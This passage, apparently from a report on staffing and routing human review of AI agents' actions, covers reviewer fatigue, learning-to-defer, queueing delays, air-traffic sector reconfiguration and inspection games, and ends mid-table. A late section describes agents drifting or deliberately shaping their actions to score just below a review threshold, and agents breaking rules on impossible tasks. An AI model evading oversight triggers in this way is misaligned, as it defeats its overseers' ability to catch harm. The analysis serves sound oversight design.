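reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far, including the current one, and C, the reviewer's capacity, is the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. The 45th review is 20 past capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. Reliability falls to its minimum of 0.2 at the 65th review and stays there.

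Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through either because it scored too low to be escalated or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
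| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let through 13 to 17 percentage points more danger than escalating at the safest rate. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue. No real reviewers took part, and the capacities, the rate of decline and the minimum are all assumed. If the reviewer's accuracy never fell, escalating everything would catch the most danger. Turan's reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early.

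The rates of 64% to 72% are not a target for everyday use either. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous, so leaving any action unreviewed was risky. Where danger is rare and the score is reasonably good, the safest rate would probably be much lower.

The order of the reviews matters as much as their number. Suppose ten of 100 actions are dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. One policy escalates the 30 actions with the highest scores, including eight of the dangerous ones. If those eight are spread evenly among the 30, Turan's formula implies that the reviewer catches 7.9 of them on average. If all 100 actions are escalated as they arrive, the reviewer receives all ten dangerous ones but catches only 5.6 on average, having grown tired from checking harmless ones.

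If the reviewer instead takes the 30 highest-scoring actions first and then the other 70, the expected number of dangerous actions caught rises to about 8.7. Under this formula, adding reviews to the end of a ranked queue cannot reduce safety, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions. Over-escalation does harm because the reviewer takes actions in the order they arrive. Where actions can wait, sorting them by score avoids that harm, at least until fatigue carries over into the next day.

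### Learning to defer

Another approach is to train a model to decide which cases people should handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a method from 1970, in which software hands over any case it is unsure about. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that a person may do no better on those cases. They proposed learning to defer, which considers the person's mistakes as well as the model's. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a case and the person has 60%, the model should keep it.

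Most later methods placed no limit on how many cases one person could receive and treated all errors as equally costly. Many also needed every expert's answer to every training example. Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints) to avoid these problems. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly. It can learn from past cases that only one analyst reviewed.
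3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each analyst's limit.

Assigning the batch together can make a large difference. Suppose a senior analyst has a 95% chance of judging the first case correctly and a 90% chance on the second, while a junior analyst has chances of 90% and 60%. Each can take one case. If the first case goes to the better analyst, the junior gets the second, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.8.

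The researchers tested DeCCaF on alerts about bank account applications, using nine simulated analysts and six combinations of alert volume and error costs. On average, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a false alarm, the cost per 100 cases was 3.4 with DeCCaF, compared with 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with the classifier alone. DeCCaF did clearly better than the earlier method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it was not clearly better than random assignment.

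DeCCaF limits how many cases an analyst gets but assumes that accuracy stays the same up to the limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, which drops that assumption. Its simulated reviewers improve as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve. With one set of parameter values, a reviewer in a 200-image session starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after ten reviews, falls to 85% after 75 and levels off near 70%.

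Each image sent to the person makes them slightly more tired for the next one, so FALCON has to plan ahead. It assigns each image to the person or the AI model based on the image itself and the number of images the person has already handled. During training, it receives a reward for each correct answer and a penalty for using the person more or less than the organisation intended.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. The table shows the results on the best-known set for reviewers who tired at different rates. The score is roughly the average accuracy, in per cent, across every possible division of work between person and model.

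| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's lead grew as fatigue increased, which we would expect if FALCON had learned to save the reviewer for the right cases. It also led by 2.5 to 4.6 points when tested on a fatigue pattern that none of the methods had trained on.

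There is little evidence from real people. Zhang and colleagues simulated reviewers of colon tissue images whose accuracy declined along a published curve from real radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancers those radiologists caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best in the simulation. However, in the model every case is equally tiring and nobody recovers during a session.

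Neither system is ready to route the actions of AI agents. FALCON counts every error equally, so if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, approving everything would be 99.9% accurate. DeCCaF gives some errors more weight than others but leaves out fatigue. A combined system would need an estimate of each reviewer's accuracy on each kind of action, and an organisation with few confirmed examples of dangerous actions would struggle to provide one. DeCCaF's model of its analysts did worse than chance at predicting their correct decisions in the two scenarios that gave false alarms the least weight.

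Such a system could also be unfair to good reviewers. Alves and colleagues warn that analysts who receive the hardest cases may appear to perform worse, and suggest giving everyone some random cases for comparison.

### Why reviewers need spare time

A team that can do 90 reviews an hour cannot keep up with 90 escalations an hour without long delays, because escalations do not arrive evenly. Reviewers cannot save up the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next rush. For one reviewer, the simplest queueing model gives

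average wait = review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

where the busy share is the fraction of time the reviewer spends on reviews. The model assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for enforcing rules on AI agents as they run, gives the version for several reviewers who share a queue. The table applies both to reviews that take two minutes on average.

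| Busy share | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, three reviewers | Escalations an hour, three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 19 seconds | 45 |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 72 |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 81 |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 12 minutes | 85.5 |
| 99% | 198 minutes | 65 minutes | 89.1 |

With three reviewers, raising escalations by 10%, from 81 to 89.1 an hour, makes the average wait 12 times as long. The team can clear a backlog only in its spare time, so if ten extra requests arrive at once, it needs about 33 minutes to work them off when it is normally busy 80% of the time, and more than an hour at 90%. Experts proposed the same two percentages as limits on the share of an air traffic controller's time that traffic should fill.

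Makhijani and colleagues found the same steep rise in a simulation of Facebook's review teams. Moving one queue of posts to reviewers in Texas increased the hours of work there by about 3% and raised the share of time those reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to complete a review rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

Delay becomes a safety problem when the wait for review lasts until no one can stop or undo the action. Besanson argues that the organisation must then add reviewers, change what it escalates or block the action. In one of his examples, an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a decision, and the system refuses it if none arrives.

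Waits vary a great deal, so some requests can miss that deadline even when the average wait is five minutes. With three reviewers busy 90% of the time, about 18% of requests would wait more than ten minutes, compared with about 3% if the reviewers were busy 80% of the time. The model assumes that no request leaves the queue early, and removing expired ones would shorten the wait for the rest. Refusing expired requests by default suits purchases, but it can be unsafe for vehicles, as Waymo's stopped cars were themselves a hazard.

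Faster reviews may not save time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models teams that check AI output, and it includes the time spent fixing missed errors as well as the time spent on review. Suppose 5% of tasks need 20 minutes of repairs after a two-minute review, and 15% need them after a one-minute review. Including repairs, each task then takes an average of three minutes of human time with the longer review and four with the shorter one.

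A fixed escalation threshold underuses reviewers when few requests arrive and overloads them when many do. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a threshold that changes with the length of the queue. The rule sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to software exceeds the delay that the review would cause for other posts, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did better than rules that ignored the queue, although the model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly.

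An organisation could do the same for AI agents by setting a threshold for how much harm a minute of review must prevent, and raising it as the queue grows. At a threshold of 0.1 units of harm a minute, both the database change and the refund would go to a reviewer. At 0.3, only the refund would. If the reviewer has tired to a reliability of 0.6, the refund's priority falls from 0.45 to 0.27, below the higher threshold, and the system would have to hold it for someone fresher, refuse it or let it run. If the threshold stays high for hours, the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer agents at work, because a better ranking will not clear the queue.

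## Models of when to move reviewers

A ranked queue shows a reviewer what to check next, but the organisation also has to decide which agents each reviewer is responsible for. Moving work from a reviewer who has fallen behind to a colleague with little to do could prevent harm, but the move takes time and attention. Air traffic researchers have built algorithms for a very similar decision. These compare the drawbacks of changing the airspace sectors with those of leaving a controller overloaded.

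### The cost of overload and the cost of change

Bloem and Gupta, in *Configuring Airspace Sectors with Approximate Dynamic Programming*, model a supervisor who can regroup sectors every 15 minutes. Each controller team works one position, which covers one or more neighbouring sectors. The model takes the number of teams on duty as given, so the supervisor chooses only how to divide the sectors among them. The aim is to minimise the expected total, over the whole day, of

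cost of a time step = workload cost + β × reconfiguration cost

A position's load is its highest aircraft count in the 15 minutes divided by its monitor alert parameter. A load of 0.9 or less costs nothing. Above that, the position's workload cost is

(10 × (load − 0.9))²

A position at its limit therefore has a cost of 1, one 10% over has a cost of 4, and one 20% over has a cost of 9. The reconfiguration cost is the number of positions in the new configuration that did not exist in the old one. Bloem and Gupta set its weight, β, to 1.

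Suppose a team has 22 aircraft and a limit of 20. No spare team is available, so splitting this position means combining two quiet ones elsewhere. That creates three new positions and adds a penalty of 3. The overload adds a penalty of 4 every 15 minutes, so the change lowers the total penalty within the first 15 minutes if it causes no new overload. If the team had 20 aircraft, the overload would add 1 every 15 minutes, and the change would lower the total only if the overload lasted more than 45 minutes.

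The model also allows for errors in the traffic forecast. It draws many possible aircraft counts from the pattern of past errors and averages the resulting costs. If the forecast for this team is 18 aircraft and certain to be right, the expected workload cost is zero. If 16 and 20 are equally likely, the average is still 18 but the expected cost is 0.5, because the quiet outcome does not offset the busy one. Uncertainty therefore raises the expected cost of a position near its limit, even when the average forecast stays the same.

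### Planning one step ahead or a whole day

Bloem and Gupta compare three ways to choose the configurations. The simplest is a rule that looks only 15 minutes ahead and leaves out the reconfiguration cost. If a position's average predicted load is too high, or another team becomes available, the rule splits the busiest position. If a team leaves, it combines a quiet position with a neighbour.

The exact method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the day. It first calculates the penalty for each configuration in the last time step. For each earlier step, it then selects the configuration with the lowest sum of immediate penalty and expected later penalty. It may select a slightly worse configuration at 9:00 because that leaves less to change at 9:15.

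A compromise called rollouts tries each possible next configuration and simulates using the short-sighted rule for the following four hours. It then picks the configuration with the lowest total cost.

The researchers tested all three on 19 cases from Cleveland Center, using traffic from three days in February 2007. They also calculated the cost of the configurations supervisors had actually used.

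| Method | Average cost, relative to the exact method | Highest cost in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rollouts | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Short-sighted rule | 1.17 | 2.10 |
| Supervisors' actual choices | 1.22 | 2.17 |

These cases had at most 24 possible configurations. Bloem and Gupta also tried a hypothetical area with 11 sectors and 8,362 configurations, where the exact method had not finished after ten hours. Rollouts took about 100 seconds per decision and reduced the quantity being minimized by 18% on average compared with the short-sighted rule.

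The supervisors' result does not mean that an algorithm would cut controllers' workload by a fifth, because the supervisors were not trying to minimise the measure used, and Bloem and Gupta chose its weights. The test also favoured planning ahead because it treated forecasts as equally accurate 15 minutes and several hours ahead. The Fort Worth study found that forecasts can be badly wrong even 20 minutes ahead.

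### Different prices for different changes

Counting new positions gives the same result whether a change moves two aircraft or 12. A later NASA model by Bloem, Drew and colleagues, in *Advisory Algorithm for Scheduling Open Sectors, Operating Positions, and Workstations*, estimates the work in more detail. It distinguishes adding a second controller to a sector from moving airspace to another workstation, where a different controller takes over.

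| Change | Fixed cost | Cost per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second controller to a sector | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Remove the second controller | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Move part of a sector to another workstation | 1 for each new sector | 2 if it moves, 0.5 if it stays |

In a sector with ten aircraft, adding a second controller has a cost of 6.45. Removing one has a lower cost, 3.01, because the controller who stays already knows almost everything the departing one knows. Splitting the sector so that five aircraft move to another workstation has a cost of 2 + 10 + 2.5 = 14.5. If the split is uneven, the busier part should stay where it is, because the cost is 11.5 for moving three aircraft and 17.5 for moving seven.

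These penalties are based mainly on the answers of five experts, who said that describing a single aircraft takes more effort than all the general items in a briefing. The researchers set the overall weight on changes by comparing the algorithm's choices with those of Cleveland supervisors on 38 days in 2011. As a result, the algorithm changes sectors about as readily as the supervisors did, but the comparison does not show whether the supervisors were right.

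The model also penalises too little traffic, because a controller with nothing to do may lose concentration. The preferred load is 30% to 65% of the limit for a controller working alone and 50% to 90% for two controllers working together.

Bloem and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on two invented traffic patterns. In both, an extra controller became available at 13:15, traffic dipped at around 13:30, and a surge followed. When the surge was large, the algorithm split the sector at 13:35. When it was smaller, the algorithm added a second controller at 13:30. In both cases it delayed the change until the dip, when there were fewer aircraft to hand over. The researchers designed both cases to have obvious answers, so the results do not show how well the algorithm would work on an ordinary day.

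The same reasoning suggests handing over AI agents just before a predicted surge. It also suggests that adding a second reviewer to a group may be easier than reassigning some of its agents, because the first reviewer can still answer questions.

### How many configurations a day are useful

*Operational Dynamic Configuration Analysis* (Lai and Zelinski, 2010) examines every sector change at Kansas City Center on February 8, 2007, a busy day with good weather. Of the 78 changes, some reflected training or staff breaks, and others were brief steps towards a larger change. Removing the briefest steps and repeated entries left 55 configurations. Most changes affected only two sectors.

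Lai and Zelinski then looked for a smaller set of configurations that could represent the whole day in simulations. They grouped similar configurations and measured how well one from each group represented the rest. The match improved rapidly up to three configurations and slowly after that. The three had 7, 34 and 26 sectors and lasted about 7, 13 and 4 hours, respectively. They note that this fits earlier work, which found that two or three configurations are adequate on a day with good weather.

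The finding is better evidence for preparing a few basic layouts and making small adjustments around them than for making only two changes a day. Moving directly between the three configurations would have changed 34 sectors at once in the morning and 23 in the evening, whereas actual changes affected 2.8 sectors on average. An organisation with AI agents might have one grouping for business hours, one for nights and one for large software releases.

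### When moving a reviewer pays

Suppose that moving a reviewer to a busy group of agents causes 2 units of harm, because the reviewer misses more at first and some of the agents they leave behind go unchecked. After that, the move prevents 3 more units of harm an hour than leaving the reviewer in place. It breaks even after

2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 hours, or 40 minutes.

A 30-minute surge is too short to justify the move. If the surge lasts two hours, the move prevents 6 units and adds 2, for a net reduction of 4. If moving back adds another 2, the surge has to last more than 80 minutes to justify the move.

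Likewise, Savai's *A graph based algorithm for adaptable dynamic airspace configuration for NextGen* proposes that the benefit of a new sector design should "sufficiently exceed" the cost of the transition. The risk level that justifies moving a reviewer should therefore differ from the level that justifies moving them back.

For example, a reviewer might prevent 5 units of harm an hour by working with group A. Each move adds 2 units of harm, and conditions usually last about an hour. The reviewer should move to group B only if they would prevent more than 7 units an hour there. Once at B, they should return only when they would prevent less than 3 units an hour by staying. Between 3 and 7, they should stay wherever they are, because any extra harm prevented by moving would be less than the 2 units the move adds.

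With a single threshold of 5, a fluctuation between 4.9 and 5.1 could send the reviewer back and forth, and each move would lose 2 units to gain 0.1 an hour. The two thresholds need not be equally far from 5. If the reviewer knows group A well and loses only 0.5 units by returning, they should go back when the figure for B drops below 4.5.

### When the forecast may be wrong

An organisation rarely knows how long a surge will last. Suppose it is equally likely to last 10 or 90 minutes. The average is 50 minutes, longer than the 40-minute break-even time, so moving reviewers immediately looks worthwhile. If we ignore the cost of moving them back, the move loses 1.5 units in a short surge and gains 2.5 in a long one, an average gain of 0.5.

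Waiting ten minutes is better. If the surge ends, the reviewer stays put and loses nothing. If it continues, 80 minutes remain and the move gains 2 units. The average gain is therefore 1 unit, twice the gain from moving immediately. Waiting is less attractive if most of the harm would occur in the first few minutes, or if the reviewer could not clear the backlog that would build up.

The forecast surge may also never arrive. If a surge would last two hours, moving a reviewer in advance saves 6 units when the forecast is right and loses 2 units whether or not it is right. The move is worthwhile on average only if the forecast is right more than a third of the time. An alert should therefore include both the expected size of an overload and the probability that it will last long enough to justify moving a reviewer.

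*Probabilistic Complexity in support of Airspace Capacity Management Optimisation* (Zheng Zhang, Puntero Parla and Sánchez Cidoncha, 2021) describes a tool that estimates the chance of an overload from past errors in flights' predicted arrival times. These errors shrink as the arrival time approaches. In one example, there is a 30% chance of a six-minute overload and a 10% chance of a 14-minute one. The tool has one limit for complexity that a controller should never face, and a lower limit for complexity that is acceptable only for a short time. Planners can use it to choose a configuration up to 20 minutes before it takes effect.

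Another approach is to choose a plan that still works if traffic is heavier than forecast. *A robust optimization approach for dynamic airspace configuration* (2025) tests this with traffic data from Madrid and finds that even moderate caution can significantly affect excess traffic. For AI agents, a cautious plan might keep one reviewer lightly loaded during a software release. That reviewer would prevent less harm on a normal day but be available if several agents failed at once.

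### Four responses to a surge

Moving a reviewer is only one way to handle a surge.

| Response | Air traffic equivalent | When it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a reviewer to the busy group | Adding a second controller to a sector | The group's agents share files or tasks and are hard to separate | The reviewer's own group gets less attention |
| Give some of the agents to other reviewers | Splitting or redrawing sectors | Colleagues have spare time and the agents work separately | Each new reviewer has to learn the agents |
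| Call in a reserve | Opening another position | The surge will outlast the time needed to arrive and get a briefing | Pay, and the reserve's training |
| Slow or pause agents | Holding flights on the ground | All reviewers are busy, or the danger is spreading | Delayed work, and tasks left half finished |

Suppose three reviewers can each handle 30 requests an hour, but one receives 40 and the others receive 15 each. If one of the quieter reviewers joins the busy group, the third has to cover both of the other groups and receives 30 requests an hour, which leaves no spare time. If the busy reviewer instead hands over agents that make 16 requests an hour, half to each colleague, the three receive 24, 23 and 23. Regrouping the agents spreads the work more evenly here, but two reviewers have to learn new agents.

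Neither response is enough when the whole team is overloaded. If 50 agents together make 110 requests an hour and the team can handle 90, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. A reserve reviewer who needs 15 minutes to arrive and 15 for a briefing starts work when ten requests are waiting. The team can then handle 120 an hour and clears the backlog in another hour.

Reserve reviewers also have to be qualified for the work. CORDIS's *Industrial Research & Validation for Master Plan Phase C*, a European call for research, suggests standardising procedures so that controllers need less training to work in additional sectors. A standard format for agents' histories and permissions could similarly help reviewers take over an unfamiliar group of agents.

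Pausing agents works faster. The organisation would have to pause ten of the 50 to bring requests below 90 an hour, or 18 to keep the team at most 80% busy and avoid long queues. It could do this while the reserve is on the way, then restart the agents a few at a time so that their requests don't all arrive at once.

It is usually safest to delay work before it begins. An aircraft can easily wait before takeoff, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. The organisation should therefore first stop assigning new tasks, then let running agents continue with harmless steps such as reading and drafting, and pause an agent mid-task only if continuing is more dangerous than stopping. Developers would need to build safe stopping points into long tasks.

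These responses can also work together, as they did when planners in NASA's 2010 simulation both moved boundaries and rerouted aircraft.

### Taking back control of a single agent

An organisation also has to decide how closely a person should supervise an agent after something goes wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose mistakes make further mistakes more likely. In one recorded coding session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although the step was in code it had inspected. An agent that keeps relying on such a false belief may make more errors.

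The model represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

current incident rate = baseline rate + the fading effects of past incidents

Suppose the baseline rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident raises the rate by 0.5, an increase that halves every hour. Just after a first incident, the rate is 0.6 an hour. If no others follow, it falls to 0.35 after one hour and 0.225 after two. Each incident directly causes an average of 0.72 more, and those cause others, so one initial incident leads to about 3.6 in total, including itself. If checking halves the increase from every incident, the total falls to about 1.6. Intervening early can therefore prevent more than one later incident.

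At any time in the model, either the agent works on the project alone with minimal safeguards, or a person directs the work with AI help and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. The aim is to maximise the project's progress and final quality, minus penalties for operation, checking, instability and each change of control. The model assumes that the person sees every incident immediately and does not tire, and that checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another.

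A learning algorithm sets the rate at which control should change hands, rather than applying a fixed threshold. It bases the rate on the time, the project's quality, who is in control and a record of past incidents in which older ones count for less. At a rate of two changes an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes, and there is a 39% chance of a change within 15 minutes. The researchers stress that this is not an emergency stop, and that a critical incident may need an immediate override.

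Yan and colleagues tested the policy in simulations. Scores closer to zero are better, but their units have no meaning outside the model.

| Policy | Agent starts in control | Person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |
| Learned policy without the fading record | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Learned policy with the fading record | −93.6 | −94.7 |

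Without the record of when incidents occurred, the learned policy did worse than leaving a person in control throughout. But the same record did not improve the results of two other learning algorithms, so its value depends on how the system uses it.

The best amount of human control depended heavily on how much incidents affected later ones and how much human control cost. When the agent started in control, the person was in control for 0.9% of the time if incidents had half their normal effect on later ones, 46.4% at the normal level and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. The share was 76.0% when human control cost 25% less than normal and 13.7% when it cost 25% more. An organisation that misjudged either quantity could supervise far too little or far too much.

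Raising the penalty for a handoff kept whoever started in control there for longer, so the person's share of the time in control fell when the agent started and rose when the person started. The gap between the two thresholds for moving a reviewer has the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues found that recent incidents improved predictions of later ones in both coding sessions and a separate set of 950 agent runs. However, the test on coding sessions included only 52 incidents, and they call their analysis exploratory. An early mistake may also reflect a difficult task rather than cause the later mistakes. It would then still be a useful warning, but correcting it might not prevent the others.

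The data do not show how much human checking would weaken a chain of incidents. If reviewers miss most of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, taking control would help less than it does in the model. The model also covers only one agent and one supervisor. Yan and colleagues leave dividing human oversight among connected agents to future work.

### Dynamic sectors in practice

Supervisors already split and combine prepared sectors every day. Sectors that software redraws to fit the traffic are much less established, at least in Europe. In *SDO 3*, part of the European plan for air traffic management, the European air traffic research partnership SESAR JU still lists putting finer and more dynamic airspace configurations into service as a goal. Its *Executive Summary* of the plan also describes configuring airspace in near real time as a future capability.

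Progress reports show the same difference between prepared and more flexible layouts. According to EUROCONTROL's *LSSIP 2025 United Kingdom* (2026), the UK had finished introducing a system for managing predefined airspace configurations by the end of 2025, while a related objective on the flexible use of airspace was 83% complete. An earlier European progress report, *ATM Master Plan* (2022), links that objective to automated support for dynamic sectors and gives the end of 2026 as the expected completion date. The objective also covers civil-military cooperation, so the 83% does not measure how often anyone uses dynamic sectors.

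Researchers are testing more ambitious systems. *SMARTS solution for airspace design and configuration* (Lema-Esposto, De Urrengoechea and colleagues, 2025) describes software that designs sectors and plans configurations in near real time. The researchers tested it for Madrid's control centre with 2023 traffic data and report that it balanced controllers' workload. Lancaster University describes a three-day exercise in which the team tried the system on simulated traffic.

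Existing methods may also be too slow. *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control* (Dhodapkar, Smidt and colleagues, 2026) argues that they need too much computing to run as often as controllers would need. Its model picked a grid of sectors in less than a thousandth of a second and chose the same grid as an exhaustive search in 91% of test cases. But some of those cases were synthetic, and the grids are for a proposed system in which aircraft coordinate with one another.

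The studies behind these models used traffic records and simulations, not teams of people reviewing AI agents. An organisation that wants to reassign reviewers would have to measure for itself what it gains and loses by doing so. It could keep the groups fixed in some randomly chosen weeks and apply a break-even rule in the others. It could then plant the same kinds of error in both sets of weeks and compare how many the reviewers catch, including in the groups that lose a reviewer.

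## How agents could avoid a risk trigger, and what random checks add

Agents can change their behaviour in response to the rule an organisation uses to select actions for review, a possibility that the models of queues and reassignments leave out. If agents' dangerous actions come to score just below the threshold, the reviewers' queue will look safe while those actions cause harm without being reviewed.

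### Drift and deliberate evasion

An agent can drift below the risk threshold without intending to. Suppose it can do a job in two ways, one with a risk score just above the threshold and the other just below, and it starts out using the lower-scoring way 10% of the time. Escalations cause delays, so the higher-scoring way earns 20% less credit on the developers' measure of success. If each round of training shifts the odds in proportion to credit, the agent will use the lower-scoring way about half the time after ten rounds and 91% of the time after 20. Staff can cause the same drift without any training if they keep the agents that interrupt them least and replace the others.

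Drift is harmless if the lower-scoring way of working is safer. For example, an agent that starts making a backup before it deletes data should get a lower score. Drift is a problem when the score falls but the danger stays the same.

Deliberate evasion means that an agent, or an outsider who controls one, acts in order to avoid the trigger. It can begin as soon as the rule changes, whereas drift builds over many rounds of training or selection. A growing cluster of scores just below the threshold could be a sign of either.

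### Scores that their subjects can change

The study of this problem is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that knows children do better if their parents own many books. If the school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a goal.

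Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other then changes their own features if the gain from acceptance exceeds the loss from making the change. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and those with 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and each point they add to their score subtracts a third. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by two points to be accepted, but not by three, so a rule that accepts scores of 52 or more sorts everyone correctly.

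By the same reasoning, an organisation could lower its risk threshold by the most that agents would find worth taking off their scores. The drawback would be more false alarms, comparable to the pointless effort that qualified applicants with 50 or 51 points have to make to reach 52. But if an agent can change its score with almost no effort, no threshold will separate disguised dangerous actions from safe ones.

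Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues note that information can leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people who cannot see the rule will still try to adapt to it. Secrecy does nothing to prevent drift, because training responds to which actions cause delays, whether or not the agent knows anything about the rule.

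### The deterrence condition

An organisation can also try to make violations unprofitable by checking for them. The theory of inspection games grew out of arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

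Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out when inspection deters. Suppose a violation gains G if nobody detects it and costs L if somebody does, compared with following the rules. If the chance of detection is p, the average result of a violation is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is below zero, so that violating does not pay, when

p > G ÷ (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 9, the chance of detection must exceed 10%. To detect a violation, a reviewer has to both check the action and recognise the problem. If reviewers catch 80% of the violations they check, the organisation must check more than 10% ÷ 80% = 12.5% of actions. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it must check about 74%.

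The three reviewers in the opening example can check 9% of their agents' 1,000 actions an hour. Even if they chose all of those checks at random and caught 80% of the violations they reviewed, each violation would have only a 7.2% chance of being detected. That would deter violations only if L were at least about 13 times G.

Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket checks on public transport, where the required rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine. If the fare were €3 and the fine €60, inspectors would need to check 5% of passengers. Munich's figures roughly fitted the formula, but its inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. Checks deter less than their frequency suggests when people can see them coming.

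Mistaken penalties raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose reviewers wrongly penalise 10% of safe actions, and each mistaken penalty lowers the agent's result by 5. An agent that follows the rules then averages −0.5, so the chance of detection must exceed 15% instead of 10%. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) concludes that organisations should tune the amount of checking, not maximise it. In the paper's model, checks beyond the level that deters cheating only produce more false accusations.

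Organisations may find it hard to keep up checks that work. If everyone complies, inspectors find nothing and have a reason to stop, which makes violations worthwhile again. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, inspectors avoid this by committing to a policy in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) find in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the claims it receives. This suggests that fixed rates may be enough, although their model has very many small agents, none of which can affect the overall pattern alone.

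### Whether an AI agent can be deterred

A fine has no obvious meaning for an AI agent, so L must mean something else here. Suppose an agent aims only to finish its current task, and detection ends the attempt. It has a 60% chance of finishing within the rules and would certainly finish by breaking them if nobody noticed. The chance of detection must exceed 40% to deter it. If the task is impossible within the rules, the agent loses nothing by being caught, and only certain detection would work. In the METR and AI Security Institute cases, some agents had tasks that were impossible or seemed so. Developers could give such agents something to lose by rewarding them for reporting that a task cannot be done.

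An outsider who misuses an organisation's agent may lose only some effort if caught. With G = 1 and L = 0.1, the chance of detection must exceed 91% to deter the attack, which random checks cannot realistically provide. The organisation has to prevent such an attack by restricting what the agent can do.

The condition can also apply to an agent that drifts into violations without calculating their payoff. If developers train the agent on review results, an undetected violation earns G and a detected one loses L, so training favours violations on average unless the probability of detection exceeds G ÷ (G + L). Developers can set L themselves, but this training also rewards violations that reviewers fail to recognise. Developers should therefore keep the results of some checks out of training as an independent measure of how the agent behaves.

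Detecting violations is worthwhile even if it doesn't deter future ones. A reviewer who catches an action before it runs prevents that harm, and because copies of an agent tend to share its habits, one discovery can lead to a fix for all of them. A repeated violation is also easier to detect than a single one. If reviewers randomly check 1% of actions and catch 80% of the violations among them, they have a 0.8% chance of catching any particular violation, but about an 80% chance of catching at least one in 200.

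Timing still matters for irreversible actions. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time" within which inspectors must discover a violation. For a payment, that might be the few minutes before the money leaves the account. A random check the next day could reveal a recurring problem but would not recover the money.

### Why a ranked queue leaves a gap

If reviewers always check the 90 highest-scoring of 1,000 actions, the other 910 have no chance of review. The size of the penalty then makes no difference to an agent whose harmful actions score too low to be checked.

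*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) analyses how to distribute checks when someone is looking for violations that the checks are likely to miss. Its main example is a hospital that audits whether employees had good reason to open patients' records. The hospital chooses how often to audit each target and how severely to punish violations. The employee knows this policy and picks the violation that benefits them most. Heavy fines can also do harm by creating a fearful workplace.

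A hypothetical example shows why the checks should be random. A reviewer can check only one of three systems each day, and an attacker who is caught loses 5.

| System | Attacker's gain if nobody checks | Average result if the reviewer always checks payments | Average result with random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
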